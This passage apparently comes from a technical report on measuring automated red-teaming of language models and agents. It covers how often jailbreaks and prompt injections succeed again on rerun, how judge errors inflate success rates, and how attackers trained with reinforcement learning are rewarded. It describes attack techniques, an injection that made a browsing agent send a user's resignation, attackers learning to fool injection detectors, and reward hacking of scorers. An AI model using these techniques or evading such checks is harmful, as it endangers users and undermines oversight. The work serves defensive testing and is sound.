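Hughes and colleagues also ran the best-known test of whether successful attacks are repeatable. Their method makes small random changes to a harmful request, such as changing the capitalization of text or the speed of audio, until the model complies with one version. With up to 10,000 tries per request, it succeeded on 78% of 159 HarmBench requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 89% against GPT-4o. They then sent each successful prompt to the same model another 100 times at temperature 1.

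On average, the prompts worked again 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. The paper's text figures don't quite agree. The table's caption gives 32%, but the six models in the table average 28.6%. The caption also gives 47% at temperature zero, where the models average 32.8%, so the individual entries are probably more reliable. They range from 14.9% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are now old, and the exact rates matter less than the fact that a typical winning prompt failed more often than it worked.

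Hughes and colleagues checked by hand every response that their classifier flagged in the search, so most of the original successes were real. The low rerun rates come mainly from selection among random responses. Suppose that 99% of an attacker's ideas work 1% of the time and the other 1% work half the time. Among attacks that succeed on their only try, two thirds are of the weak kind. If $p$ is the success probability of a randomly chosen attack, the expected rerun rate of one that has succeeded once is

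$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]},$$

which is about 17% here. That is almost twelve times the average for all the attacker's ideas, so one success is real evidence of a better attack. It is still poor evidence of a reliable one.

At temperature 0, most of the prompts either kept working or kept failing, so a developer can learn a lot from a few reruns. At temperature 1, the success rates are spread more widely, and it takes many more reruns to tell an attack that works 10% of the time from one that works 40%.

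Later measurements suggest that attacks written by people are more likely to succeed again when repeated. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, collected about 272,000 attempts from 464 competitors against 13 models. They reran 2,679 of the successful prompt injections, including on the models that those attacks had originally beaten. Many failed the second time, but the success rate on the rerun was at least 50% for the Claude and GPT models and about as high for several less robust ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

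People designed these attacks, while the earlier search used random distortions, which probably explains some of the difference. The models and goals also differ. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep its final message free of clues, as graded by a judge model. Some reruns may have failed only on the second condition. The rates are averages over many attacks, so 50% could mean that half the attacks always work or that every attack works half the time.

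The same harmful request can produce different verdicts on different runs, even without a jailbreak. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests without jailbreaks. Each model answered each request 20 times, once at each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds. Depending on the model, the verdict changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. At temperature zero, it still changed for 5% to 12%, partly because the judge model was inconsistent. Requests that a model complied with more often had less stable verdicts, so verdicts on successful attacks should vary more than verdicts on these requests, which were mostly refused.

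### Successes that were never real

An attack that succeeds in 30% of reruns did still succeed once. Other apparent successes are only scoring errors, and how many there are depends heavily on what the scorer checks.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. They judged success in three ways. A keyword check passed any response that contained no phrase from a list of refusals. A trained classifier gave each response a risk score. The third judge, Qwen3-30B, used a written rubric covering whether the response refused and how specific and convincing it was.

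A separate experiment sent each of the 50 requests to Llama 2-7B unchanged, 100 times, at temperature 0.8, and counted a request as broken if any of the 100 answers succeeded. The keyword check gave a success rate of 100%, the classifier 80% and the rubric judge 50%. An informal reading by hand put it at about 42%. The keyword check, classifier and rubric judge had all given 0% for this model in the main benchmark, which used a single answer per request.

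So about half the requests that passed the keyword check were probably not broken in any useful sense. Some answers without a refusal phrase were incoherent and merely contained words from the request. The 50% figure is also uncertain, because it is unclear from the paper whether the rubric judge evaluated all 100 answers or only one that a separate scorer had picked. If it evaluated only one, it may have missed some successes.

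The keyword check was even less accurate on an attack that translates the request into a less common language. Across the three models, the attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to the keywords and 2.7% according to the rubric. In 31 of the 50 final responses from one model, the target only translated the request back into English, so the response contained no refusal phrase but didn't answer the request either.

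Nguyen and colleagues also reversed a ranking by rearranging the attempts. They compared two attacks on Vicuna-7B, one that sets the request in a fictional scenario and one that repeatedly rewrites it, using the same rubric judge throughout.

| Attack | Original attempts | Success | Revised attempts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional scenario | One response | 32% | Five responses to the same text | 66% |
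| Rewriting | Five separate searches of up to five revisions | 64% | One search of up to five revisions | 16% |

Five repeats roughly doubled the first attack's success rate without improving the attack. The rewriting attack lost both attempts and starting points, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Nguyen and colleagues ran each arrangement only once and had not validated the rubric judge independently. But a fall from 32 successes to eight on 50 goals is too large to dismiss as a minor fluctuation.

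Judges can distort comparisons even when the number of attempts is fixed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example in which two systems differ only in how accurately the judge scores their outputs, yet their expected success rates are 46% and 60%. Someone comparing attackers trained against different targets could mistake such a gap for a difference in skill.

Two studies that had people check flagged responses reach rather different conclusions about how much this matters. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people label 6,642 responses that one judge model had flagged as harmful. Four other judges did only slightly better than chance at telling the real successes from the false ones. They may do better on a wider set of responses, since most failed attempts are plain refusals and easy to recognise. But a best-round reward selects responses that a judge has already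 flagged. In one comparison of attacks, the random-distortion method had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for false successes.

Beyer and colleagues had two people grade 400 responses the judge had flagged. The judge was right about 59% of those from a single try, and 54% of those where it had flagged only one of many responses to an attack. Yet correcting for these errors hardly changed the success rates within 50 tries. For a gradient-based attack on Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell from 65% to 62%.

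Much of the disagreement comes from the arithmetic. The comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies the success rate by the share of flagged responses that are genuine, which treats each broken goal as having only one flagged response. If 54% are genuine, a 65% success rate would fall to 35%. Beyer and colleagues estimate the chance that at least one of a goal's flagged responses is genuine. With three flagged responses and independent errors, that chance is $1 - 0.46^3$, or about 90%.

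Their correction is reasonable if the judge's errors are random, but too small if the judge makes the same mistake every time on a particular goal. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found such goals, where several judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. It recommends collecting several flagged responses per goal instead of stopping at the first. This helps with random errors, but only an outside check helps with consistent ones.

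### When a rare success still matters

A red team can reasonably answer that an attack doesn't need to be reliable. If an attack works 5% of the time, someone who sends it 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a report on a competition with 1.8 million attempts, argues that even a low success rate is worrying because one exploit can compromise a whole system. Nguyen and colleagues draw a similar lesson from repeating their requests, because the rubric judge and the informal reading both found real failures that a single refusal would have hidden.

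This answer holds when the success is real, one success is enough to do the damage, and further tries are cheap and go unnoticed. Hughes and colleagues, for example, estimated that 100 tries per request against GPT-4o cost about $9, and their attack succeeded on about half the requests. An attacker can also spread the tries over many victims. If someone sends the same malicious email to 1,000 people whose assistants obey it 1% of the time, about ten of the assistants will obey.

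Defences can make retrying less effective. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a prompt injection challenge, teams that eventually succeeded had first failed an average of 89 times against a text classifier and 506 times against a judge model. The number of failures varied hugely between teams, and teams kept changing their attacks. But hundreds of failures give a defender many chances to notice. If a service blocks an account after five suspicious requests, an attack that works 5% of the time has only a 23% chance of succeeding before the block.

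The argument doesn't apply to false successes. If the scorer marked a harmless response as a success, sending the attack again can at most produce another scoring error.

A rare success is also less useful to a developer who wants to test a fix. An attack with a 5% rerun rate fails 20 times in a row 36% of the time, even without a fix. Even for an attack that works 30% of the time, one clean run after a patch is almost no evidence that the patch worked. So a developer needs the rerun rate whether or not rare successes count as failures.

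### Rerunning the best attack

The check itself is simple, although several details can spoil it.

1. Save the exact text of the best attack, the response that earned its score, and the target's version and settings. For a success in a conversation, save all the messages up to that point.
2. Choose the number of reruns in advance, and leave the original success out of the count. The developer saved the attack because it succeeded, so including that success would bias the rate upwards.
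3. Send the attack to fresh copies of the target at the settings that users will have. Check that each response is newly generated, with its own random seed and no cache. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, the stored responses to one attack were all genuine but amounted to one attempt repeated.
4. Score the new responses with a second judge that played no part in training. A program that looks for a specific forbidden action is better still, where the goal allows one.
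5. Send the unmodified request the same number of times, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend. If it succeeds just as often, the attack has added nothing.
6. Report the number of successes, the number of reruns and an interval for the rerun rate.

The organisers of the competition in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* checked successful attacks with a second, stricter judge model before adding them to a benchmark. But two judges can agree and both be wrong. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, when all the other judges got a response wrong, the remaining one usually did too. A person should therefore read at least a sample of the responses that both judges pass.

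The number of reruns needed depends on how random the target's answers are. Larsen compared small samples with the verdict from a model's full set of answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, a single answer agreed with that verdict 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1. Three answers at temperature 1 raised agreement to about 95%. Those figures are for judging whether a model usually refuses, and estimating how often an attack works takes more runs. Twenty is a reasonable start, and adds an eighth to the 160 attempts already made on a goal.

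### An example with 20 reruns

Suppose the best attack on a goal got the maximum score of 1 in training. The developer reruns it 20 times, and the second judge passes seven of the responses. The rerun rate is $\hat{p} = 7/20 = 35\%$.

A common choice of interval for a proportion like this is the Wilson interval, which Larsen also uses. It behaves sensibly with small samples and with rates near 0 or 1. For $n$ reruns, it is

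$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. Here it runs from 18% to 57%. The attack is clearly more than a fluke, but the developer can't yet say whether it works one time in five or more than half the time. For someone with five independent tries, the same interval translates into a chance of success between 63% and 98%.

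The result would be less clear with no successes. The interval for 0 out of 20 is 0% to 16%, so the attack could still work one time in ten. The developer can say that the attack is unreliable, but not that the original success was a scoring error. Reading the saved response may show whether it was.

The second judge's own errors matter most when the rerun rate is low. If it wrongly passes a share $\alpha$ of failures and misses a share $\beta$ of successes, an estimate of the true rate is

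$$\frac{\hat{p} - \alpha}{1 - \alpha - \beta}.$$

Correcting for the judge error rates measured in *ATTCK-R* lowers a rerun rate of 35% only to 34%, but it lowers a rate of 10%, or two passes in 20, to 0.6%. A judge with those error rates would pass about two responses in 20 even if the attack never worked. The correction relies on error rates measured on similar responses, so it is no substitute for reading the two responses that passed.

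Luck can also inflate the rerun score if the developer reruns many attacks and keeps the one with the highest success rate. Suppose each of 32 sessions supplies one attack, and each attack really works 20% of the time. If the developer reruns each attack 20 times, the best of the 32 will succeed about eight times on average, an apparent rate of 40%. The developer should then rerun that attack another 20 times and report only the new result.

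## Checking whether the best score measured the right thing

Rerunning an attack shows whether its score was a fluke, but not whether the score measured the right thing. If the attacker finds a trick that raises the score without achieving the goal, the trick may work on every rerun and look more dependable than a real attack. Reruns also don't reveal when a real success was only momentary. If an agent starts a forbidden action and then abandons it, a scorer that counts the start will count it again each time.

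### One exploited round is enough

Reward hacking means raising a score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Suppose a trick always scores 1 and the attacker's honest attempts score 0.3. If the attacker uses the trick once in a five-round session, the best-round reward is 1 whichever round the trick comes in. The mean reward is 0.44, and the final-round reward is 1 only if the trick comes last.

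The attacker is also likely to discover the trick sooner with a best-round reward. If the trick appears by chance in 2% of rounds, a group of 32 five-round sessions has a 96% chance of containing it at least once, but only a 48% chance of containing it in a final round. About three sessions in the group then get the high score, and GRPO magnifies it as it does random scoring errors. Unlike the effects of random errors, these effects don't cancel, because sessions that share a trick all push the attacker in the same direction. A best-round reward amplifies rare real successes in the same way, so only the scorer can distinguish them from the trick.

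Nasr and colleagues had this problem when they trained their attacker against StruQ. The goal was to make the target model print a particular phrase, and the score measured how probable the model found that phrase. The attacker could write the phrase as well as the text around it, and it learned to repeat a string many times, which makes a language model more likely to echo it. Its scores rose because of this known bias of language models, so they were weak evidence about the defence.

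The researchers checked all their attacks by hand to make sure that none exploited the scorer, so their reported success rates shouldn't include such cases. But checking afterwards doesn't help the attacker, which has already spent part of its training exploiting the scorer. They recommend using scores that closely match real success and regularly reading what the attacker writes.

### False wins in a bank's red-teaming

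Researchers at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia focused on this problem in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*. They trained an attacker against guardrails, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. When they checked early results by hand, they found the rewards could overstate the number of real breaks. For example, a guardrail that is offline can look like one the attacker has beaten.

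They set three conditions for a reward. It should be informative, meaning it separates stronger attacks from weaker ones. It should be valid, meaning it reflects a verified outcome and not a fault in the testing software. And it should have goal integrity, meaning it rewards the attacker for achieving the goal it was given and not a different one.

The study focuses on two kinds of false win. The first occurs in a task where the attacker must get a given piece of personal information, such as a phone number, past a detector. If the attacker leaves the number out or changes a digit, the detector hasn't missed the original number, but the attack can still be scored as a win. The second occurs when a judge model counts an attack as successful even though it achieved something other than its goal. In the researchers' invented example, the goal is to obtain a chocolate-cake recipe, but the target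 gives out someone's email address and phone number instead. This is a serious failure by the target, but the attack didn't achieve its goal.

To catch missing information, the researchers tested programs that check whether the exact value can still be recovered from the attack. Checking this is harder than searching for the value, because a legitimate attack may disguise it with unusual characters. The table shows results on 800 test cases from the attacker's own output.

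| Checker | Missing values it accepted | Present values it rejected | Median time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier language-model check | 13.5% | 11.0% | Not given |
| GLM-OCR, which reads the text as an image, plus a matching program | 5.0% | 19.0% | 0.32 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.0% | 3.5% | 3.6 seconds |
| Jev, a specialised decision model | 2.5% | 3.0% | 0.18 seconds |

The bank's attacker makes single attempts, but wrong acceptances would do more damage under a best-round reward. If an attacker left out the value in all five rounds and the checker's errors were independent, the earlier check would accept at least one round in 52% of sessions, and Jev would do so in 12%. Wrong rejections matter less when a session has several successes, because another round can supply the best score. A developer using a best-round reward should therefore lean towards the stricter check,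 unless successes are so rare that wrongly rejecting one would matter.

To prevent wrong-goal wins, the bank's scorer already specified which goal the judge, Opus 4.8, should consider and vetoed breaks that belonged to another goal, but some false wins still got through. The researchers collected 274 successes where the judge's explanation suggested a mismatch, and one author confirmed that all were false. Jev rejected 223 of them (81.4%).

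Jev is strict in general, but that doesn't explain the whole result, because it rejected only about a third of the breaks that Opus had credited in a much larger set of recorded responses. Nobody checked that larger set independently, so it isn't clear how many real breaks Jev would reject. The researchers picked the 274 cases for their suspicious explanations, so they don't show how common false wins are.

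A small judge model called Laya agreed with Opus on 52.7% of responses before training on Opus's verdicts and on 92.3% afterwards. That agreement isn't enough to validate Laya as a judge, because it may well repeat Opus's mistakes. The researchers don't report how Laya did on the 274 false wins.

The study tested all these checks on stored data and didn't measure how they affect training, so there is no evidence yet that an attacker trained with them finds more real weaknesses.

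### Checking rounds before taking the best

In a session with several rounds, the check has to come before the maximum. Let $v_t$ be 1 if round $t$ passes the validity check and 0 if it fails. The reward is then

$$R = \max_{1 \le t \le T} v_t s_t.$$

Suppose the five rounds of a session score 0.3, 0.7, 1, 0.2 and 0.4, and the third attack is invalid. Removing invalid attacks before picking the best score gives a reward of 0.7. A developer who checks only the top-scoring round, and gives the session zero if that round is invalid, would lose the valid 0.7 from the second round.

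Checking every round takes almost ten minutes of judge time per goal (160 checks at 3.6 seconds each), although the checks can run in parallel. Checking the highest-scoring round first and working down until one passes gives the same reward with fewer checks. If the first check usually succeeds, 32 sessions need about 32 checks, or two minutes.

The check should also multiply the score, as it does here, rather than add a bonus. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, required their attacker to put each attack inside special markers because it sometimes wrote endless text otherwise. When they gave a separate reward for correct formatting, the attacker learned the format and neglected the attack, even when the bonus was small. They then rewarded only attacks that succeeded and followed the format.

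The main drawback of strict checks is that they make rewards rarer. When Wen and colleagues trained an attacker using plain GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward, it learned to succeed about 60% of the time against an undefended Llama model, but almost never against well-defended ones. They addressed this by training on an easy target and a hard one together, with partial reward for breaking only one. This attacker succeeded in 98% of test cases against GPT-4o, while an attacker trained on the easy target alone succeeded in none.

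The attacker can also learn to fool a model that does the checking. In another experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the attacker for evading a language model that detects prompt injections. The detection rate fell from 85% to zero, while attack success fell only from 100% to 97%. That detector screened attacks and didn't verify successes, but the attacker has the same incentive to fool any judge whose verdict affects its reward. This is another reason to keep one check out of training, although it means building and validating two checks.

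### Signs that the attacker is exploiting the scorer

The clearest warning sign is a best score that keeps rising during training while held-out scores for the same attacks stay flat. Rescoring the attacks with the training scorer won't reveal the problem, because an exploit raises those scores too. Responses that achieved the wrong goal are easy to find by reading the top-scoring responses next to their intended goals.

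Strange outputs that resemble one another are a weaker sign that the score measured the wrong thing. The attackers that Wen and colleagues trained tended to settle on one pattern for every goal, even though a program had verified that the target really took the forbidden action. A sudden jump in the score is also ambiguous, since the jump against Data Sentinel happened because the attacker had found a real way past the defence.

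Automatic measures of similarity can also be misleading. When Wen and colleagues added a reward for variety, the attacker changed letter case or put irrelevant questions in front of the same basic attack. In one run, the reward used a measure of how close the attacks were in meaning. The similarity score from a separate judge model, which played no part in that run's reward, fell too, from 0.96 to 0.01. Only reading the attacks revealed that the strategy had hardly changed.

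### Successes that don't last

Accurate scores can still reward the wrong thing. One refinement round may be a long run in which an agent opens pages, fills in forms and sends messages. If the scorer counts only the most harmful moment of each run, and the reward counts only the best run, then the reward depends on a single moment across all the runs. Nothing that happens after that moment can lower the reward, so the attacker isn't trained to keep a success, make the agent finish the task or stop at the right time.

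*ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for agents that browse the web, shows how large the difference between engagement and attack success can be. Agents engaged with malicious pop-ups in 52.4% of cases, but the attack achieved its goal by the end in only 17.1%. For attacks that distract the agent with other page content, the figures were 47.0% and 17.8%. The agents may have started the attacker's task and then abandoned it. Newer models rarely engaged. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in at most 5.4% of cases for any of the four attack types that work through the web page's environment.

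The choice of what to count can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Suppose attack X gets an agent to start a forbidden action in 52% of rounds and finish it in 17%, much like the pop-ups, while attack Y gets it to start in 30% and finish in 25%. Over five independent rounds, the agent starts the action at least once in 97% of sessions with X and 83% with Y. But it finishes the action at least once in only 61% of sessions with X, compared with 76% with Y. A best-round reward that counts starts would therefore train the attacker towards X, even though Y is more likely to get the agent to finish the action.

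Some scorers count a start as success. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), for example, a judge's instructions define success as any step towards the attacker's goal, or even a commitment to pursue it. This gives the attacker useful feedback early on, when no attack fully works, but it would be far too generous as a measure of final success.

The same gap appears in conversations when a target complies and then goes back to refusing, as it often did with GOAT. Whether this matters depends on the harm. A later refusal doesn't undo a disclosure, as *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* notes. But if the goal is to leave a security setting off, the attack fails if the agent switches it off and then restores it. A forbidden code in a draft reply may do no harm if the agent removes it before sending.

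Some benchmarks record these stages separately. *Not an A11y* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, has separate labels for adopting an injected instruction, taking an unauthorised action and completing the attack. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) also records whether an agent returns to its proper task after departing from it. Returning doesn't prove that the attack failed, since the agent may already have done the damage. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) similarly notes that software agents can carry out the malicious request and then finish the user's task.

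When a goal needs to last, the warning sign is that the peak score within each run rises while the score at the end of the same run stays flat. The gap between a session's best and last rounds is much less informative, because rewarding the best round encourages risky experiments at the end.

### How robotics benchmarks count success

Robotics researchers have dealt with this problem for years, because a robot can easily move an object through the right position without keeping it there. In *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware*, Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues (2023) had a three-fingered robot push a cube to a target or lift it into a given position. They counted an episode as a success only if the cube was in place at the end, but they also reported *transient success*, meaning the cube was in place at some point during the episode.

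Their data allow a comparison between a skilled policy and a weak one. One dataset contains only expert episodes. Another combines the same episodes with an equal number from the weak policy, which is an early version of the controller with noise added to its movements. Subtracting the expert episodes from the combined dataset gives approximate rates for the weak policy alone.

| Task | Expert, at any time | Expert, at the end | Weak policy, at any time | Weak policy, at the end |
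|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, simulated | 94% | 94% | 78% | 12% |
| Push, real robot | 98% | 92% | 46% | 10% |
| Lift, simulated | 98% | 88% | 88% | 12% |
| Lift, real robot | 86% | 68% | 46% | 12% |

In the simulated lifting task, the two policies have similar success rates when success at any moment counts (98% and 88%), but the expert succeeds about seven times as often when only the end counts. Most of the expert's advantage is in holding the cube, which the any-time measure doesn't capture. A developer who compares versions of an attacker only by their peak scores could miss a similar difference.

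Gürtler and colleagues still think brief successes are worth recording. A learning method that combines parts of different episodes could use the start of an episode that later went wrong. Similarly, a red team can keep a half-successful attack for later training without counting it as a full success.

Other robotics benchmarks count an attempt as successful if it succeeds at any step. *SOLE-R1* (2026) does this explicitly, even when the robot lifts an object only briefly. The widely used Meta-World benchmark does too, although *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) notes that this is less restrictive than requiring success at the end.

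The easier measure can cause problems when one task leads into another. In *ManiSkill-HAB*, Shukla, Tao and Su (2024) trained a simulated household robot in separate skills, such as picking up and placing objects. They chose the final version of each skill by how often it succeeded at least once during an attempt, and the robot moved on to the next skill at the first moment of success. On some longer tasks, the robot did worse than the separate skills' success rates would predict. Shukla and colleagues suggest that some skills may have started from a bad position or disturbed objects that were already in place.

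### Scoring the end state or requiring a holding period

One fix is to score only the final state of the run. *Video2Sim2Real* (2026) does this for a robot hand, with different conditions for each task. After placing an object, the hand must have let go of it, but after pouring, it must still be holding the container.

Another repair is to require the success to last. *ManiSkill* (2021) requires a door or drawer to stay still for a period after the robot opens it, and *ManiUnit* (2026) requires the goal to hold for ten consecutive video frames. If $g_t$ is 1 when the goal holds at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, the score for a holding period of $m$ steps is

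$$\max_t \; \min(g_t, g_{t+1}, \ldots, g_{t+m-1}).$$

With $m = 1$ this is success at any step. The table compares the three rules on runs of ten steps.

| Steps at which the goal holds | Any step | Last step | Three steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 only | Success | Failure | Failure |
| 3 to 6 | Success | Failure | Success |
| 10 only | Success | Success | Failure |
| 7 to 10 | Success | Success | Success |

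The last-step rule can reward a success that just happens to fall on the last step, as the third row shows, while the holding rule counts a success that later disappears. A developer who needs a lasting success at the end can require the goal to hold for the last few steps.

Both repairs take more computation, because the run can't stop at the first success. In a conversation, a holding period of three more turns adds three target responses to every successful session, so the extra computation grows as the attacker improves. The developer also has to decide what to send in those turns, since a message that openly asks for more harm could itself trigger the refusal.

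Scoring the end state can also hide a weakness. *Render Before Reading* (2026) compares a strict count, which requires the attacker's goal to be completed with the right details, with a relaxed one that includes attempts. A transfer to the wrong account counts only under the relaxed rule. Attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 with its default instructions had a strict success rate of zero, but in the records the model had often postponed financial actions because it lacked details. The researchers had to tell it that it had enough information to act before they could test its resistance properly. Attempts are therefore worth recording even when they earn no reward.

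Checking that an attack is complete can take a lot of human work. For *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026), reviewers read all 1,200 transcripts and counted an attack only if the agent had achieved the whole malicious objective. Reviewers who read every attempt in the recipe of Nasr and colleagues would get through fewer than eight goals in 1,200 readings. A program that inspects the final state takes much less work to run, but someone has to write one for each kind of goal.

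Full success may also be too rare to learn from at first. As a compromise, the developer can give 1 for a finished action and a smaller score for one that the agent only starts. Over five independent rounds, attack Y from above earns a higher expected reward than X if a start is worth less than about 0.52. With a single round, the limit would be about 0.27. Extra rounds raise the limit because a finished action in any round replaces the partial credit. The limit depends on the attacks, so the developer should lower the partial credit if starts keep increasing and finished actions don't.

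## Paying for one submitted attack that is run again

A developer can build the rerun into the reward instead of adding it afterwards. Under a submitted-attack reward, the attacker may test ideas on the target, but these practice runs earn no reward. It then submits one attack, and the reward depends only on how that attack does in a new run.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker with a practice phase of this kind. The attacker targets the agent in Atlas, a web browser in which ChatGPT reads pages, clicks and types for the user. While reasoning, the attacker can send a candidate injection to a simulator, which simulates how the browser agent would respond and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the injection and repeats this several times before committing to a final attack.

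OpenAI says that the record gives the attacker more information than a single pass or fail, and that outsiders can't see the agent's reasoning. It chose reinforcement learning partly because the harmful tasks are long, so success comes late and rarely. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. The post doesn't specify the reward, so practice runs may have counted toward it.

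### How GPT-Red earns its reward

OpenAI was more explicit about GPT-Red, the attacker it announced in July 2026. Each session starts from an ordinary task for the target, such as searching documents or editing code, and one place where an outsider could plausibly put text. That place could be a search result, the body of an email or an unprivileged file. GPT-Red receives a goal and, usually, the user's latest message and what that place originally contained.

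GPT-Red then writes candidate attacks as files in a terminal and uses a second tool to send a file to the target, which runs with the attack in place. The result can include the target's actions, feedback from judge models and the probabilities the target gave to its own words. GPT-Red can edit the file and try again, or write a program that tests many variants at once, up to a limit on queries.

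When GPT-Red finishes or runs out of time, it submits one file. The trainer discards the intermediate runs and uses programs and language models to check that the attack is valid, for example that it meets limits on format and length. An invalid attack earns zero reward. If the attack is valid, the trainer inserts it into the original task and runs the target again from that point.

For prompt injections, the reward depends on whether the target carried out the attacker's goal in this last run. For jailbreaks, the reward is higher the closer the response comes to the most harmful answer possible, as measured by a rubric. Two more filters apply to jailbreaks. One rejects those that already contain the harmful material and only ask the target to rework it, and the other rejects those that don't look like a plausible conversation.

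Rerunning an attack doesn't catch attacks that exploit the scorer. OpenAI reports that its attackers commonly exploit ambiguously worded rules. In one example, a program that enforces a ban on symbols also rejects an ordinary answer in Chinese.

### Training the targets at the same time

GPT-Red's targets were language models that were also being trained. They earned rewards for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. The extra final run that decided GPT-Red's reward also supplied the target's training example.

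In controlled experiments, the attacker's success rate dropped each time the target learned to resist its current approach, then recovered when the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the target. Attackers trained against a fixed target became better at breaking that target and worse at breaking others.

Training against a single target often led the attacker to settle on a narrow class of attacks, even when the target was also learning. Adding targets helped. After a run against nine frozen models, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others, which suggests the attacker had learned to look for each model's own weaknesses.

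OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 and trained it with roughly as much compute as went into the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. Few developers could repeat that. GPT-Red's results are also weak evidence for the submitted-attack reward, because a model this strong, with this much training, might have done as well under a different reward.

### What the GPT-Red figures count

Some of the published results are shares of problems or scenarios broken, and others are averages over attempts.

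| Test | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Queries in sequence against independent attempts | Sequence does better for the same number of queries | Problems with at least one success |
| GPT-Red and human red-teamers against GPT-5.1 | 84% and 13% | Scenarios with a successful attack |
| GPT-Red's direct injections against GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% | Average over all attempts |
| Indirect injections against GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% | Average over attempts |

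The comparison in the first row used an untrained attacker working from instructions. It either queried the target repeatedly, reading each result, or made the same number of independent attempts. The advantage of reading the results grew with the number of queries. This supports giving an attacker a query tool, as Jain and colleagues did in their control experiment, but it can't show which reward to train with, because no training took place and the measure itself was best-of-N.

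OpenAI's announcement gives the 84% and 13% as shares of scenarios in a copy of the prompt injection competition run by Dziemian and colleagues. The accompanying paper calls the same comparison an average attack success rate. The two descriptions agree if each scenario contributes one attack, but neither document specifies whether it does. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without querying the target, and much better with the query tool. So GPT-Red's lead over people comes partly from the tool and partly from training.

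The GPT-5.6 results cover direct and indirect injections. A direct injection comes in a chat message that tries to override higher-priority instructions, while an indirect one is in material that an agent reads. TechRepublic points out that the figures don't give the probability of a breach in production. The tests also left out the protections a real product puts around the model, which raises the success rate.

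GPT-5.6 did worse on material that OpenAI had kept out of its training. OpenAI ran each of GPT-Red's attacks several times, then trained GPT-5.6 on the half with the lower average success rates and tested it on the other half. It also held back whole datasets and all agentic coding tasks. Across these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks on average. Some of the failures reflect grading noise and ambiguous tasks, but 0.05% is still the most favorable of the available figures.

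GPT-5.6 also resisted every stored human attack from the competition, as the one apparent success was a grading error. Those attacks were fixed texts written against older models, so this was a much easier test. OpenAI has since used its latest internal attackers in new rounds of automated red-teaming for GPT-6 Astra.

### Paying for reliability

Suppose attack X works 25% of the time and attack Y 80%. If the attacker sends the same attack in all five rounds, the expected best-round rewards are

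$$1 - 0.75^5 \approx 0.76 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.2^5 \approx 1.00.$$

With a single fresh run, the average reward is 0.25 for X and 0.80 for Y. Y's reward is more than three times X's, compared with about 1.3 times under the best-round reward. With 20 tries instead of five, X's average best-round reward would be 0.997, almost the same as Y's.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which narrows the difference between the two rules. Suppose half the sessions in a large group use X and half use Y. The last column shows the average advantage of the Y sessions, and the average for the X sessions is the negative of that number.

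| Reward | X | Y | Average advantage of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five tries | 0.76 | 1.00 | +0.37 |
| One fresh run | 0.25 | 0.80 | +0.55 |
| Average of five fresh runs | 0.25 | 0.80 | +0.83 |

Rewarding the result of one fresh run pushes the attacker towards Y about one and a half times as hard as the best-round reward does. The push is no stronger than that because a single pass or fail is a noisy measure of a success rate, and X still gets full reward a quarter of the time.

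The submitted-attack reward also trains the attacker to choose well. Suppose it has found both X and Y but doesn't know their success rates. It submits whichever succeeded more often when it tried them, picking at random if they tie.

| Practice runs of each attack | Best-round reward | Reward for the submitted attack |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Two | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Enough to be certain | 1.00 | 0.80 |

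An attacker already gets 0.98 from four practice runs under the best-round reward, whether or not it can tell which attack is better. With the submitted-attack reward, it benefits from repeating a promising attack before submitting it. This leaves fewer queries for finding new attacks, so a developer should allow more queries than under a best-round reward.

### What the rule costs

The extra run itself takes little compute. With five practice runs per session, it raises the number of target runs in a group of 32 sessions from 160 to 192.

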